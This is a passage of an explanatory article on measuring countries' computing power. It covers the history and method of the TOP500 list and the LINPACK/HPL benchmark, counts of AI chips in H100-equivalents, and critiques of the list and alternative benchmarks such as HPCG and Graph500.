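# Measuring national computing power, from the TOP500 list to counts of AI clusters

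## What does it mean to measure a country's computing power?

A country's computing power is the amount of calculation that the computers available to it can do in a given time. Since 1993 the usual measure has been the TOP500, a list of the 500 most powerful supercomputers known to its compilers, published every June and November. The Associated Press (2026) described the list as "sometimes viewed as a measure of a nation's technological prowess", but it is a limited measure because it ranks individual machines by their performance on one mathematical problem. In the past few years companies have built far larger machines for artificial intelligence and have mostly kept them off the list, so researchers and governments have begun to count AI chips and data centres instead.

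Any measure of a country's computing power depends on choices that the headline figure doesn't show: what counts as a calculation, whether to rely on the hardware's specification or a timed run, whether to count one machine or all of them, and which country to credit.

### Operations per second

Computer scientists measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point number consists of some digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so the same format can hold the mass of a star or of an electron. One operation is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. A gigaflop/s is a billion (10^9) operations per second, a teraflop/s is 10^12, a petaflop/s is 10^15 and an exaflop/s is 10^18. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32 billion years to do what an exaflop/s machine does in one second.

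A figure in FLOP/s means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the computer uses to store each number. At 64 bits (FP64), a number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits. At 16 bits (FP16) it carries about three, and at 8 bits (FP8) roughly one. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* specify 64 bits for every result on the list. That precision suits scientific simulation, where a program may repeat a calculation millions of times and small rounding errors accumulate. Neural networks, the models behind current AI, can work with much coarser numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, points out that higher-bit formats also take more storage and computation, so AI developers have been moving to lower precision.

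Chips can calculate much faster at lower precision. Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022 that became the standard hardware for AI, has a peak speed of 67 teraflop/s in FP64 and 3,958 teraflop/s in FP8, according to a datasheet that Cisco hosts. The FP8 figure assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip. Without that assumption, the peak is about 1,980 teraflop/s, still some thirty times the FP64 figure. An owner of 15,000 H100s could therefore correctly advertise a machine of one, thirty or sixty exaflop/s, depending on the convention used.

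How machines compare also depends on the numerical precision used. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compares Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku. Eagle is about a quarter faster on LINPACK, the FP64 benchmark behind the TOP500. In FP8 it is nearly seven times as fast, because Eagle runs on H100s and Fugaku has no chips designed for low-precision work.

### Chips, clusters and peak speed

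Fugaku's processors are central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary programs. An AI chip, or accelerator, gives up much of a CPU's flexibility to be faster at multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres are AI chips, and so are Google's TPUs. For chips outside an existing catalogue of AI hardware, Pilz and colleagues looked for support for low-precision formats, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, fast memory, and past use in training a notable AI model. The boundary between CPUs and AI chips is still not always clear. They were unsure whether to count Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese system whose processors serve mainly as CPUs but can also do 16-bit arithmetic, and eventually included it.

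Engineers reach very high computing speeds by joining thousands of chips into a cluster. The chips exchange data over a network called the interconnect. If it is slow, even fast processors sit idle until results arrive from other chips. The TOP500's compilers give the example of a simple Ethernet network, where every message shares one wire and performance gets much worse as the machine grows.

A cluster also differs from a site. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one AI data centre if they share a hardware owner or facility operator and are, as a rule of thumb, within 10 kilometres of each other, whether or not a network links them. Its figure for a large data centre may therefore cover several clusters.

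A simple measure of a cluster's speed is its theoretical peak, which TOP500 calls a "paper computation". For a single processor, this is the number of operations it can complete in one clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. An old Intel Itanium 2 completed four operations per cycle at 1.5 billion cycles per second, which gives 6 gigaflop/s. A cluster's peak also depends on its number of cores. LineShine, the Chinese machine that has held first place on the list since June 2026, has 13,789,440 processor cores running at 1.55 billion cycles per second. TOP500 (2026) lists its peak as 2,736 petaflop/s, which works out to 128 operations per core per cycle.

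No program runs at a computer's peak speed, because processors wait for memory and for one another. How close a program gets also depends on the algorithm, the compiler and how much effort people put into tuning the code. Measured speed comes from timing a real program, which for the TOP500 means solving one very large system of linear equations. LineShine reached 2,198 petaflop/s, about 80 percent of its peak. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reached 1,809 petaflop/s, or 64 percent of its peak of 2,821. The TOP500 ranks machines by measured speed, so LineShine places above El Capitan despite its lower peak.

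Counts of AI hardware generally use advertised performance instead of a benchmark run. Pilz and colleagues added up the advertised peak of each chip, using figures that don't assume some of the values are zeros. A TOP500 score and an AI cluster's rating therefore differ in numerical precision and in whether anyone ran a program to measure them, so comparing them directly in exaflop/s is a common mistake.

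AI chips vary so much in performance that simply counting them is misleading too. Analysts therefore measure computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit Epoch AI defines as the peak performance of one H100. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 at about 2.5. A hundred thousand Ascend 910Cs would then equal about 76,000 H100s, and a hundred thousand B300s about 250,000.

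The H100-equivalent has no standard definition. Pilz and colleagues use two in the same paper and advise readers to treat the unit only as a general guide to scale. For national totals, they take each system's speed at the lowest precision its chips support, down to 8 bits, and divide it by the H100's 8-bit speed. In a table of leading machines, they use 16-bit speeds instead. The choice affects comparisons with China. On the 8-bit basis, the American systems in their dataset had 850,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025 and the Chinese systems had 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. Their totals in FLOP/s for the same systems, evidently at 16 bits, are 9.1 × 10^20 and 1.9 × 10^20, or slightly under five to one. Presumably a larger share of the Chinese capacity was in chips that run little or no faster at 8 bits than at 16.

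### Four meanings of national computing power

Even with the unit fixed, "national computing power" can mean at least four things: a country's fastest machine, its number of large machines, its total installed capacity, or the capacity its users can access.

The fastest single machine matters for problems that are hard to split, such as a simulation whose parts must exchange data at every step. Which AI site ranks first depends on the measure. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first by power capacity, at about 1,037 megawatts, while Cottier and Bye ranked Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, first by computing capacity.

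The number of large machines a country has is a better measure of the breadth of its computing power. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that the United States had 163 systems in the November 2026 list and China had 18. By that count, China ranked seventh among countries and regions, even though it had the top-ranked machine.

Total installed stock includes all computing hardware, even the thousands of clusters too small or too obscure for any ranking. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported from Epoch AI's data that the sixty or so giant AI data centres then running or under construction accounted for only roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing. Analysts can estimate the stock from total chip sales, without having to find the machines. Epoch AI did this for the world in January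 2026 and got more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

Reachable capacity is the hardest of the four to determine. Cloud companies rent out computing over the internet, so a laboratory in a country with no large machines can use chips on another continent, if it can pay and nobody forbids it. But Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand AI chips, even briefly, can cost more than academic researchers can afford.

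Two invented countries show how far these measures can diverge. Country A has one machine of 1,000 petaflop/s, two of 150 each and seventy small clusters of 10 each. Country B has one machine of 400 petaflop/s, five of 200 each and twenty small clusters of 10 each. All speeds are at the same precision, and a machine counts as large if it runs at 100 petaflop/s or more. Companies in A rent 600 petaflop/s of their capacity to customers in B.

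| Measure | Country A | Country B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest single machine (petaflop/s) | 1,000 | 400 | A |
| Number of large machines | 3 | 6 | B |
| Total installed stock (petaflop/s) | 2,000 | 1,600 | A |
| Capacity its users can reach (petaflop/s) | 1,400 | 2,200 | B |

The lead changes with every row, even though all the measurements are correct. The count of large machines also depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off is 10 petaflop/s instead of 100, A has 73 large machines and B has 26.

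### Where a machine stands, who owns it and who uses it

In the example, the rented 600 petaflop/s are located in A, owned by companies in A and used by people in B. Real sites can involve three countries. Epoch AI's data on large AI sites, which records owners and users separately, lists Nscale, a British company, as the owner of the campus at Sines, Portugal, and Microsoft as the user. For Stargate UAE, under construction in the United Arab Emirates, it lists the Emirati company G42 as the owner and OpenAI as the user. For capacity at Batam, Indonesia, it lists Oracle, an American company, as the owner and leaves the user blank.

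The TOP500 lists the "location and country" of each installation, so a machine counts toward the country where it is located. Pilz and colleagues also assign machines by location, but they warn that location does not establish who owns a machine or who has access to it.

Which country to credit with a data centre's computing power depends on the question being asked. The host country supplies the electricity and can regulate the building or shut it down. The owner's home government has legal power over the company. The user gets the results. The chip designers' home country can matter too. Pilz and colleagues argue that, because American companies dominate the design of AI chips, the US government could block supplies to a foreign project that threatened its lead. An Emirati data centre full of American chips therefore adds to the computing power of the Emirates only in a qualified sense.

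Use is the least documented of the three. Epoch AI has begun to estimate it from power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' figures, but only for five AI developers, all American-owned. It is also not always clear who counts as the user. When a student in Berlin asks a question of a chatbot that runs in Texas, an American company and a German student are both using the chips, and whoever compiles a national tally has to choose between them.

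### Who wants the number

Science ministries and research funders want to know whether their scientists can get enough computing time. They fund uses such as weather forecasting, engineering simulation, materials science and drug discovery, the examples given in People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026). The relevant measure for funders is the computing capacity their scientists can use, and a record-breaking machine closed to outside researchers adds nothing to it.

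Weapons laboratories have narrower needs and care most about the speed of one machine at high precision. El Capitan serves the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear warheads and relies on simulation because the United States no longer carries out explosive nuclear tests.

Officials who administer export controls need to measure other countries' computing power. Successive American administrations have restricted sales of chips and computing technology to China since Donald Trump's first term, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). To judge whether the restrictions work, officials need to estimate China's total stock of computing power and also how much Chinese companies rent abroad, which a count of machines in China would miss.

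AI policymakers want several of these numbers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could use data on AI machines to judge their competitiveness, plan electricity grids and perhaps one day check that other countries are keeping to an international agreement on AI. Planning a grid requires only the machines' location and power demand, but checking compliance would require knowing who was using the chips.

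The machine that ranks first on the November 2026 TOP500 list (TOP500, 2026) is in a Chinese government computing centre in Shenzhen. The largest AI sites are American and private, and their owners have not submitted them to the list.

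## How does the TOP500 list rank supercomputers?

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their performance on LINPACK, a test that involves solving linear equations. The test is fourteen years older than the list and began as an aid for users of a software library.

### From user guide to benchmark

In the 1970s Jack Dongarra, James Bunch, Cleve Moler and G. W. Stewart wrote LINPACK, a library of Fortran subroutines for solving linear equations. An appendix to their 1979 user guide listed how long 23 common computers took to solve 100 equations in 100 unknowns, so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take. *The LINPACK Benchmark* (Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet, 2002) calls the benchmark that grew out of this appendix "in some sense, an accident".

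Computer memory set the limit of 100 equations. The coefficients fill a 100-by-100 table, and most computers in 1979 had room for its 10,000 numbers. Users could estimate the time for a larger problem because the arithmetic grows with the cube of the number of equations, so 1,000 equations should take about a thousand times as long as 100.

Dongarra went on adding machines, more or less as a hobby, and by 2002 his collection covered over 1,300 systems. He published the results in a report that he kept updating, *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, which Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500* give as the benchmark's standard reference. (Netlib is an online repository of mathematical software.)

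The 100-equation problem became too small for fast machines. Its rules also barred testers from changing the program, so only the compiler could speed it up. NEC's SX-5, a Japanese supercomputer, reached 856 megaflop/s on this test, 11 percent of its peak of 8,000. Moler recalls on the MathWorks blog that Dongarra relaxed the rules as processors became faster and memories larger. A second version had 1,000 equations and let testers rewrite the solver. A third, for parallel computers, also let them choose the number of equations. The TOP500 uses this third version, and HPL is the standard program for running it.

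### From counting machines to timing them

The TOP500 list grew out of a yearly count of supercomputers. Starting in 1986, Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim in Germany presented statistics at a seminar there on how many supercomputers each manufacturer had installed worldwide. At the time, a supercomputer meant a vector computer, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once.

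Meuer got most of his data from the manufacturers. In *The Mannheim Supercomputer Statistics 1986-1992*, he writes that he could check their figures in Europe and, apart from classified machines, in the United States, but had no real chance of doing so in Japan. The TOP500 later showed that he had overcounted small Fujitsu machines there.

A count also gives the slowest model the same weight as the fastest, a problem that better data would not have solved. By the early 1990s the gap in speed was enormous. Manufacturers were also selling massively parallel machines, which combine hundreds or thousands of processors, and workstations powerful enough to blur the line between workstations and supercomputers, so it was no longer obvious what to count. Buyers and makers still wanted to know how many large systems existed, where they were located and what people used them for. TOP500's *Introduction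 and Objectives* describes providing this information as the list's purpose.

Erich Strohmaier, whose job in Meuer's group included compiling the statistics, worked out the replacement with him in 1993. According to Berkeley Lab, where Strohmaier later worked, the two men gave up on a fixed definition of a supercomputer. They knew that the world had several hundred vector supercomputers and were fairly sure that it had fewer than a thousand, so they decided to list the top 500 systems, ranked by measured performance on a benchmark. A machine counted as a supercomputer if it was among the 500 fastest, so the threshold would rise as the technology improved.

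TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* explains that the list's founders chose LINPACK because it was widely used and results existed for almost all the relevant systems. Dongarra joined them as a co-author. They filled some gaps in the first edition from other people's lists, including a 1992 report on Japanese supercomputers and weekly postings to an internet newsgroup.

*TOP500 Supercomputer Sites* (Dongarra, Meuer and Strohmaier, 1993) published the first list in June 1993. The top machine was a CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, a massively parallel computer with 1,024 processors that scored 59.7 gigaflop/s. The FP64 peak of a single H100 is over a thousand times that. The earlier Mannheim count, for 1992, covered only machines made by Cray, Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi, so its method would have left out the CM-5, which was made by Thinking Machines.

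The compilers had planned to make the list only once, for the Mannheim conference. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), they made a second list that November for a conference in the United States, and realised how useful the statistics were when they compared the two. Meuer's *The TOP500 Project of the Universities Mannheim and Tennessee* reports that the list then permanently replaced the Mannheim counts.

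### How HPL solves the equations

Whoever runs HPL first chooses n, the number of equations. The coefficients form a matrix A with n rows and n columns, which the program fills with random numbers. The matrix is dense, meaning that practically none of its entries are zero. The program then generates the right-hand sides, b, and solves Ax = b for the unknowns x.

The program uses the elimination method taught in schools. To solve x + 2y = 8 and 4x + 4y = 20, it first moves the second equation to the top because its coefficient of x is larger. It then subtracts a quarter of that equation from the other, which leaves y = 3. Substituting 3 for y in the top equation gives 4x = 8, so x = 2.

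Moving the row with the largest coefficient to the top is called partial pivoting. The program does this because dividing by a small coefficient would magnify rounding errors. The elimination is called LU factorisation because it splits A, with its rows reordered, into two triangular matrices, L and U. U holds the coefficients left after elimination (here 4x + 4y and y), and L records the multiples that the program subtracted (here one quarter). Working from the last unknown back up to the first is called back-substitution.

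On a supercomputer, most of the difficulty lies in keeping all the processors busy. Netlib's *HPL Algorithm* describes how the program divides the matrix into square blocks and distributes them over a rectangular grid of processes (running copies of the program, each with its own share of memory). In a two-by-two grid, the first two processes take alternate blocks in the first row of blocks, the other two take alternate blocks in the second row, and the pattern repeats down the matrix. This block-cyclic distribution gives every process a share of the remaining work until close to the end. Elimination finishes the matrix from the top left corner, so a process that held the whole top left quarter would run out of work early.

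HPL then goes through the matrix one strip of columns, or panel, at a time. One column of the grid factorises the panel and sends the result to the others, and all of them update the unfinished part of the matrix. These updates make up nearly all the arithmetic and consist of large matrix multiplications, which modern chips do very efficiently. The panels are the bottleneck because the other processes may have to wait for them, so HPL can start on the next panel before the current update is complete. Dongarra and his co-authors found that working one or two panels ahead usually gave the best speed. Testers can also choose the block size, the shape of the grid and one of six ways of sending out the panels. They may use the chip manufacturer's heavily tuned software for the matrix multiplications.

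After the back-substitution, the program regenerates A and b and checks the answer. The check uses variants of this ratio:

‖Ax − b‖ / (‖A‖ · ‖x‖ · n · ε)

The double bars stand for the size of a matrix or vector, and ε is the relative rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, about 10^-16. The numerator measures the residual, the amount by which the computed answer fails to satisfy the equations. HPL accepts the answer if the ratio is no more than about 1, so the error must be no worse than ordinary rounding would produce. A machine that did all the work in 16-bit arithmetic to save time would fail this test.

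### From seconds to a score

HPL starts the clock when all the processes are ready and stops it when the slowest has finished solving. Generating the matrix and checking the answer don't count. The score is a fixed number of operations divided by the time in seconds:

speed = ((2/3)n^3 + 2n^2) / time

The cubic term comes from the elimination. Removing the first unknown from the other equations takes a multiplication and a subtraction for nearly every coefficient in the matrix, or about 2n^2 operations. Removing the next takes about 2(n − 1)^2, and so on. These add up to about (2/3)n^3. The work on the right-hand sides, including back-substitution, accounts for the 2n^2 term.

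Every machine gets credit for this number of operations, however many it performs. Some methods, most famously Volker Strassen's of 1969, multiply large matrices with fewer operations. The rules exclude these methods because they would give a machine credit for arithmetic it had not done.

Suppose n is 20 million. At 8 bytes per number, the matrix takes up 8n^2 bytes, or 3.2 petabytes, roughly the memory of two hundred thousand laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Solving the system takes about 5.3 × 10^21 operations, and the 2n^2 term is too small to affect that figure. At 2 exaflop/s, the run takes about 45 minutes.

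Dongarra and his co-authors define four quantities for each machine. Rmax is its speed on the largest problem it ran, and Nmax is the order of that problem. N1/2 is the order at which it reaches half of Rmax, and Rpeak is its theoretical peak speed. The list ranks machines by Rmax. TOP500 (2026) warns that it calculates Rpeak from the advertised clock rate, which some chips can temporarily exceed, so Rmax divided by Rpeak only approximates efficiency.

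Larger problems give higher scores, but the gains shrink as the machine approaches its limit. On 64 processors of a Compaq cluster at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Dongarra and his co-authors measured 26 gigaflop/s with 5,000 equations, 45 with 10,000, 61 with 25,000 and 67.5 with 53,000. Doubling the number of equations multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the matrix size by only four. Each number that a processor fetches or receives is therefore used in about twice as many calculations, and processors spend a smaller share of the run waiting for data. Testers tend to make the problem about as large as memory allows, provided they can spare the machine for long enough.

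The list's June 2026 data file (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026) gives Nmax for each of the leading machines. The other columns below follow from the formulas above and each machine's Rmax.

| Machine | Nmax (millions) | Size of matrix (petabytes) | Operations | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 37.6 | 11.3 | 3.6 × 10^22 | 4.5 hours |
| El Capitan | 24.8 | 4.9 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1.6 hours |
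| Fugaku | 21.3 | 3.6 | 6.4 × 10^21 | 4.0 hours |
| Eagle | 11.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 33 minutes |

LineShine and Fugaku, which have no separate accelerators, ran the benchmark for four hours or more and reached about 80 percent of their peaks. El Capitan and Eagle had shorter runs and reached about 65 percent. The longer runs may explain part of the difference, but probably not all, since Germany's JUPITER Booster reached 82 percent with Nvidia chips in a run of about two hours.

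N1/2 has fallen out of use. The file lists it as zero for El Capitan, Frontier and most of the other leaders. LineShine's value is 29,880,729, which would mean that the machine lost half its speed when the problem shrank by only a fifth. That is hard to believe, since N1/2 on the Compaq cluster was about a ninth of Nmax. LineShine's figure is exactly its Nmax divided by the cube root of two, which is the order of a problem with half as much arithmetic. Evidently somebody misread the definition and calculated the number instead of measuring it. The mistake doesn't affect the ranking, but it suggests that nobody checks the minor fields closely.

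### Getting on and off the list

Owners and manufacturers voluntarily submit their own results through a web page. *Green HPC*, an analysis of the list's data by Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), describes the entries as self-reported "with almost no independent checks". HPL's residual test shows that a run produced a correct answer, but not that the hardware description or the reported time is accurate. A high rank is evidence that a machine exists and is fast, but a machine may be missing from the list because its owner didn't want to publish its results.

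Most machines leave the list because faster ones push them off the bottom. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) report that the slowest machine on the June 2026 list, at 2.66 petaflop/s, had ranked 476th six months earlier, so the 24 machines below it had dropped out. Other machines leave when their owners shut them down or replace them. The lowest number of newcomers on any list is 27, which TOP500 (2026) reports for November, so the June list had more than 24 newcomers, and a few higher-ranked machines must have been shut down or replaced too.

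Benhari and his co-authors calculated that a system stays on the list for 1.4 years on average and that 80 percent last no more than two years. The machines typically run for five to seven years, so many continue working long after they leave the list. The 1.4-year average covers the whole period since 1993 and no longer reflects current turnover. If every edition had 27 newcomers, replacing all 500 entries would take about nine years.

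### Adding up countries, vendors and sectors

Each entry lists the system's country, manufacturer and sector, and the compilers group entries by these fields to produce totals. They can count the systems in each group or add up their Rmax, and the results can differ a lot. Of the ten fastest machines in 2026, the United States has four, Italy two, and China, Germany, Japan and Switzerland one each. The United States has 48 percent of their combined speed, and China has 22 percent from its one machine, LineShine. Counts are also easier to inflate, since an owner can enter one large installation as several smaller systems.

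The categories involve some arbitrary decisions. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied the hardware platform for six of the ten fastest machines, but the list credits it with only five, because it attributes Aurora, in Illinois, to Intel as the main contractor. The list puts Microsoft's Eagle in the "Industry" sector, but a cluster that belongs to the Emirati cloud company Core42 in "Others". That cluster counts as American because it is in Buffalo, New York, and the list assigns machines to countries by location.

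### Thirty-three years of growth

The method's great strength is that it has hardly changed. The CM-5 in 1993 and LineShine in 2026 both solved a dense system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and the same formula determined how many operations each was credited with. Few other statistics on computing hardware go back as far on a consistent basis. The problem can grow with the machine, so the test has not become obsolete as the original one did. The original had only 100 equations, which take about 687,000 operations to solve, and LineShine at its rated speed would finish them in less than a trillionth of a second. Dongarra and his co-authors wrote that no single number could sum up a machine's performance, but they considered the score a useful correction to the peak speeds that manufacturers advertise.

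The list is therefore a good record of how fast the field has grown, although published growth rates need some care. *Green HPC*, by Benhari and co-authors, gives an average doubling time for Rmax of 1.87 years. Pilz and colleagues take this to mean that the largest machine on the list became 1.45 times as fast each year between 1994 and 2023. That rate is too low for the top machine. Thirty years of such growth from the CM-5's 59.7 gigaflop/s would give about 4 petaflop/s in 2023, but that year's leader, Frontier, scored 1,194 petaflop/s. *Green HPC* also has a table of growth over three four-year periods, and its figures for the top machine work out to about 1.66-fold a year between 2010 and 2022. The paper does not explain how the 1.87-year average was calculated.

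Between the first list and the latest, the top speed grew 1.70-fold a year, doubling every 16 months, but this average combines two very different periods. The top speed nearly doubled every year until June 2013, when China's Tianhe-2 led at 33.9 petaflop/s. Since then it has grown about 1.38-fold a year, doubling every two years or slightly longer.

Other analyses find a similar slowdown. *Green HPC* dates it to the second half of 2013. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) finds that Rmax has since grown in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Before that, Rmax had grown faster because builders kept adding processors. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the start of the slowdown to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling. For decades,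 until the 2000s, smaller transistors needed proportionally less power, so each generation of chips could run faster without overheating.

The total speed of all 500 machines has also followed Moore's law in recent years, doubling about every two years. It was 2.43 exaflop/s in November 2020, when TOP500 (2020) remarked on a "flattening performance growth curve", and 19.57 exaflop/s in November 2026, according to *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (ServerNews, 2026). Over the same period, the speed needed to get onto the list only slightly more than doubled, from 1.32 to 2.86 petaflop/s. Growth has become concentrated at the top, and the five fastest machines now account for nearly 38 percent of the total.

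Nearly all AI clusters date from the past decade, so the slower growth rate since 2013 is the relevant one for comparisons with them. That rate is close to the 1.45-fold a year that Pilz and colleagues use. Their figure is therefore a fair baseline for recent years, although it is far too low for the three decades it is meant to describe.

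## What does the LINPACK benchmark miss, and do other rankings do better?

LINPACK mainly measures how fast a machine does 64-bit arithmetic on numbers that are already close to its processors. Many scientific programs spend much of their time waiting for data, so a high score is a poor guide to how well a machine will run them. Dongarra said in 2013 that LINPACK's relevance "as a proxy for real application performance has become very low", although Route Fifty (2013) also quoted him as calling it "an incredibly successful metric". Since 2003 computer scientists have produced at least seven alternatives, and Dongarra helped to write three of them. Some are better tests for particular purposes, but none has enough entries to replace LINPACK as a ranking of the world's machines.

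### What LINPACK leaves out

HPL consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which uses each number many times. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 blocks of numbers takes 2 billion operations, but the two blocks and the result contain only 3 million numbers. The processor therefore does almost 700 operations for each number it moves, so slow memory barely affects the score. Testers can also partly make up for a slow network by running a larger problem.

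A weather model, by contrast, divides the atmosphere into cells and repeatedly updates each one from its neighbours, often with only a few operations per number fetched from memory. Fast processors paired with slow memory are idle most of the time when running such a program.

HPL also doesn't test storage. It generates its matrix in memory and reads nothing from disk, so a machine with very slow storage could still top the list. A run of a few hours is only a mild test of reliability, since large simulations can take days. The TOP500 publishes the power consumption of many machines but doesn't use it in the ranking. Because the rules require 64-bit arithmetic, the score gives almost no information about speed at the lower precisions that AI uses.

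### Why Blue Waters stayed off the list

Blue Waters was a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, funded by the US National Science Foundation and run by the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). In November 2012, shortly before it entered full service, its deputy project director announced that it would not appear on the TOP500 "this fall or any other time". Kramer (2012) wrote in *Top problems with the TOP500* that most people now considered the list a marketing tool or an easy way to impress politicians and funding agencies.

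Kramer's most serious charge was that the list led computer centres to buy the wrong machines. A centre that wants a high rank can spend less on memory and storage and more on processors. For the same price, Kramer wrote, NCSA could have given Blue Waters three to four times the peak speed by buying only GPU nodes, very little memory and extremely small storage. That machine would almost certainly have ranked first, but many science teams would have struggled to use it. In a talk later that month, *Is There a Life After the Top500?* (2012), Kramer said NCSA had instead bought 22,640 nodes with ordinary processors and 3,072 with GPUs, along with 1.5 petabytes of memory and over 25 petabytes of disk.

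Kramer also complained that some machines had entered the list while still at the factory, months before any scientist could use them, and that the list did not give prices even though rank depended heavily on budget. He wanted the compilers to admit only machines in service and to publish the cost and full specification of each. The 2026 list still has no column for cost. He also proposed that machines of similar size should solve a problem of fixed size, which would expose slow networks.

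NCSA measured Blue Waters by timing complete scientific programs from fields such as weather, earthquakes, astrophysics and chemistry. The timings included reading and writing files. For each program, staff divided a standard count of operations by the running time and the number of nodes used. They then multiplied the geometric mean of these per-node rates by the number of nodes in the machine. The result in November 2012 was just over 1 petaflop/s. The tests also gave some idea of reliability, since one turbulence simulation on more than 25,000 nodes ran for 72 hours and needed three restarts.

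This kind of score is a good guide for scientists who use those programs, but it would be hard to turn into a world ranking. Another centre would choose different programs, and adapting a dozen programs to a new machine takes far more work than adapting HPL.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory also had doubts about spending time on the list. In June 2013 it chose not to rerun LINPACK on Titan, which had ranked first the previous November. According to HPCwire (2013), the rerun would have taken a week, and the laboratory preferred to use the machine for science.

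Defenders of the list tend to concede that LINPACK is a poor proxy for real work but argue that it is still useful. In the comments on The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025), one reader called the ranking a good stress test for new hardware and a relatively harmless target. Someone replied that "Some data is always better than no data". The stress-test argument is sound, since a machine can't finish an HPL run unless thousands of nodes work together for hours. NCSA itself ran HPL on Blue Waters, and Kramer said the center knew exactly where the machine would have ranked but would not tell anyone.

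Whether the list is harmless depends on how many centres distort their purchases to rank higher. Kramer wrote of "notable examples" but named none, so it is unclear how common this is. NCSA was still staying off the list in November 2025, according to The Next Platform.

### Tests of memory, energy, graphs and storage

HPC Challenge dates from 2003 and came out of a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. It combines HPL with six other tests. One is a matrix multiplication. STREAM measures how fast processors read and write long rows of numbers in memory, and RandomAccess measures how fast they update memory locations scattered at random. The other three are a Fourier transform, a test of the network's delay and capacity, and a matrix transposition, which sends large amounts of data across the network.

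The suite describes a machine much more fully than HPL does, but it produces a table of results with no overall winner. Kramer suggested combining such measurements into one number, perhaps with weights of 1 for arithmetic, 10 for memory and 100 for the network. Those weights roughly compensate for machines doing arithmetic much faster than they move data. Other weights would be just as defensible and could produce a different winner.

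The Green500, which began in 2007, ranks TOP500 machines by HPL operations per second for each watt. TOP500 lists KAIROS, a small French machine, as the leader in June 2026 with 73.3 gigaflop/s per watt, although its speed put it 446th on the main list. El Capitan reached 60.9 and LineShine 52.1, because LineShine was 22 percent faster than El Capitan but used 42 percent more power.

Small machines have an advantage on the Green500 because efficiency tends to fall slightly as a system grows. The top three machines all have the same design, and the TOP500 announcement attributes their order to size. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the second machine is larger than the third. The Green500 is useful for anyone paying for electricity, but it uses the same HPL run as the TOP500, so it misses the same things about memory and storage.

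The Graph500 dates from 2010 and involves almost no floating-point arithmetic. The machine builds an enormous artificial network of points and links, similar to a social network. It then starts from one point and visits all the points one link away, then those two links away, and so on. The score is the number of links it follows per second. The next point could be anywhere in memory, so the score depends on how quickly the machine can fetch small, scattered pieces of data. The benchmark's designers had in mind work such as analysing relationships in large databases, which HPL doesn't resemble.

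The IO500, which began in 2017, ranks storage systems. Its tests write and read large files, and create, look up and delete huge numbers of small ones, using both convenient and deliberately awkward access patterns. The score is the geometric mean of the data transfer rate and the rate of file operations, so a system has to do well on both. A machine's processors have little influence on the result.

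### HPCG and sparse equations

HPCG, short for High Performance Conjugate Gradient, is the most direct challenge to HPL because it also solves a system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Dongarra and Michael Heroux of Sandia National Laboratories introduced it in June 2013. The abstract of *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems* (Dongarra and Heroux, 2013) describes HPL as "increasingly unreliable" for a growing number of scientific applications. They hoped HPCG would match scientific applications more closely and encourage manufacturers to build better-balanced machines.

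The equations in HPCG resemble those for the steady temperature in a block of metal. The program divides the block into a three-dimensional grid of cells, with one unknown for each cell. Each equation involves only a cell and its 26 nearest neighbours, so each row of the matrix has at most 27 nonzero entries, even if there are billions of cells. A matrix like this is called sparse. The program stores only the nonzero entries and the column each belongs to.

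HPCG improves a guess x step by step. At each step, it calculates the residual b − Ax, finds a direction in which to change x, and calculates how far to go in that direction. Calculating the distance requires multiplying the matrix A by the direction vector.

A one-dimensional version shows how this multiplication works. In a thin rod, each cell has two neighbours, and a typical row of the matrix contains −1, 2 and −1. If the matching entries of the vector are 3, 5 and 4, the row's result is −3 + 10 − 4 = 3. HPCG does the same with 27 entries per row.

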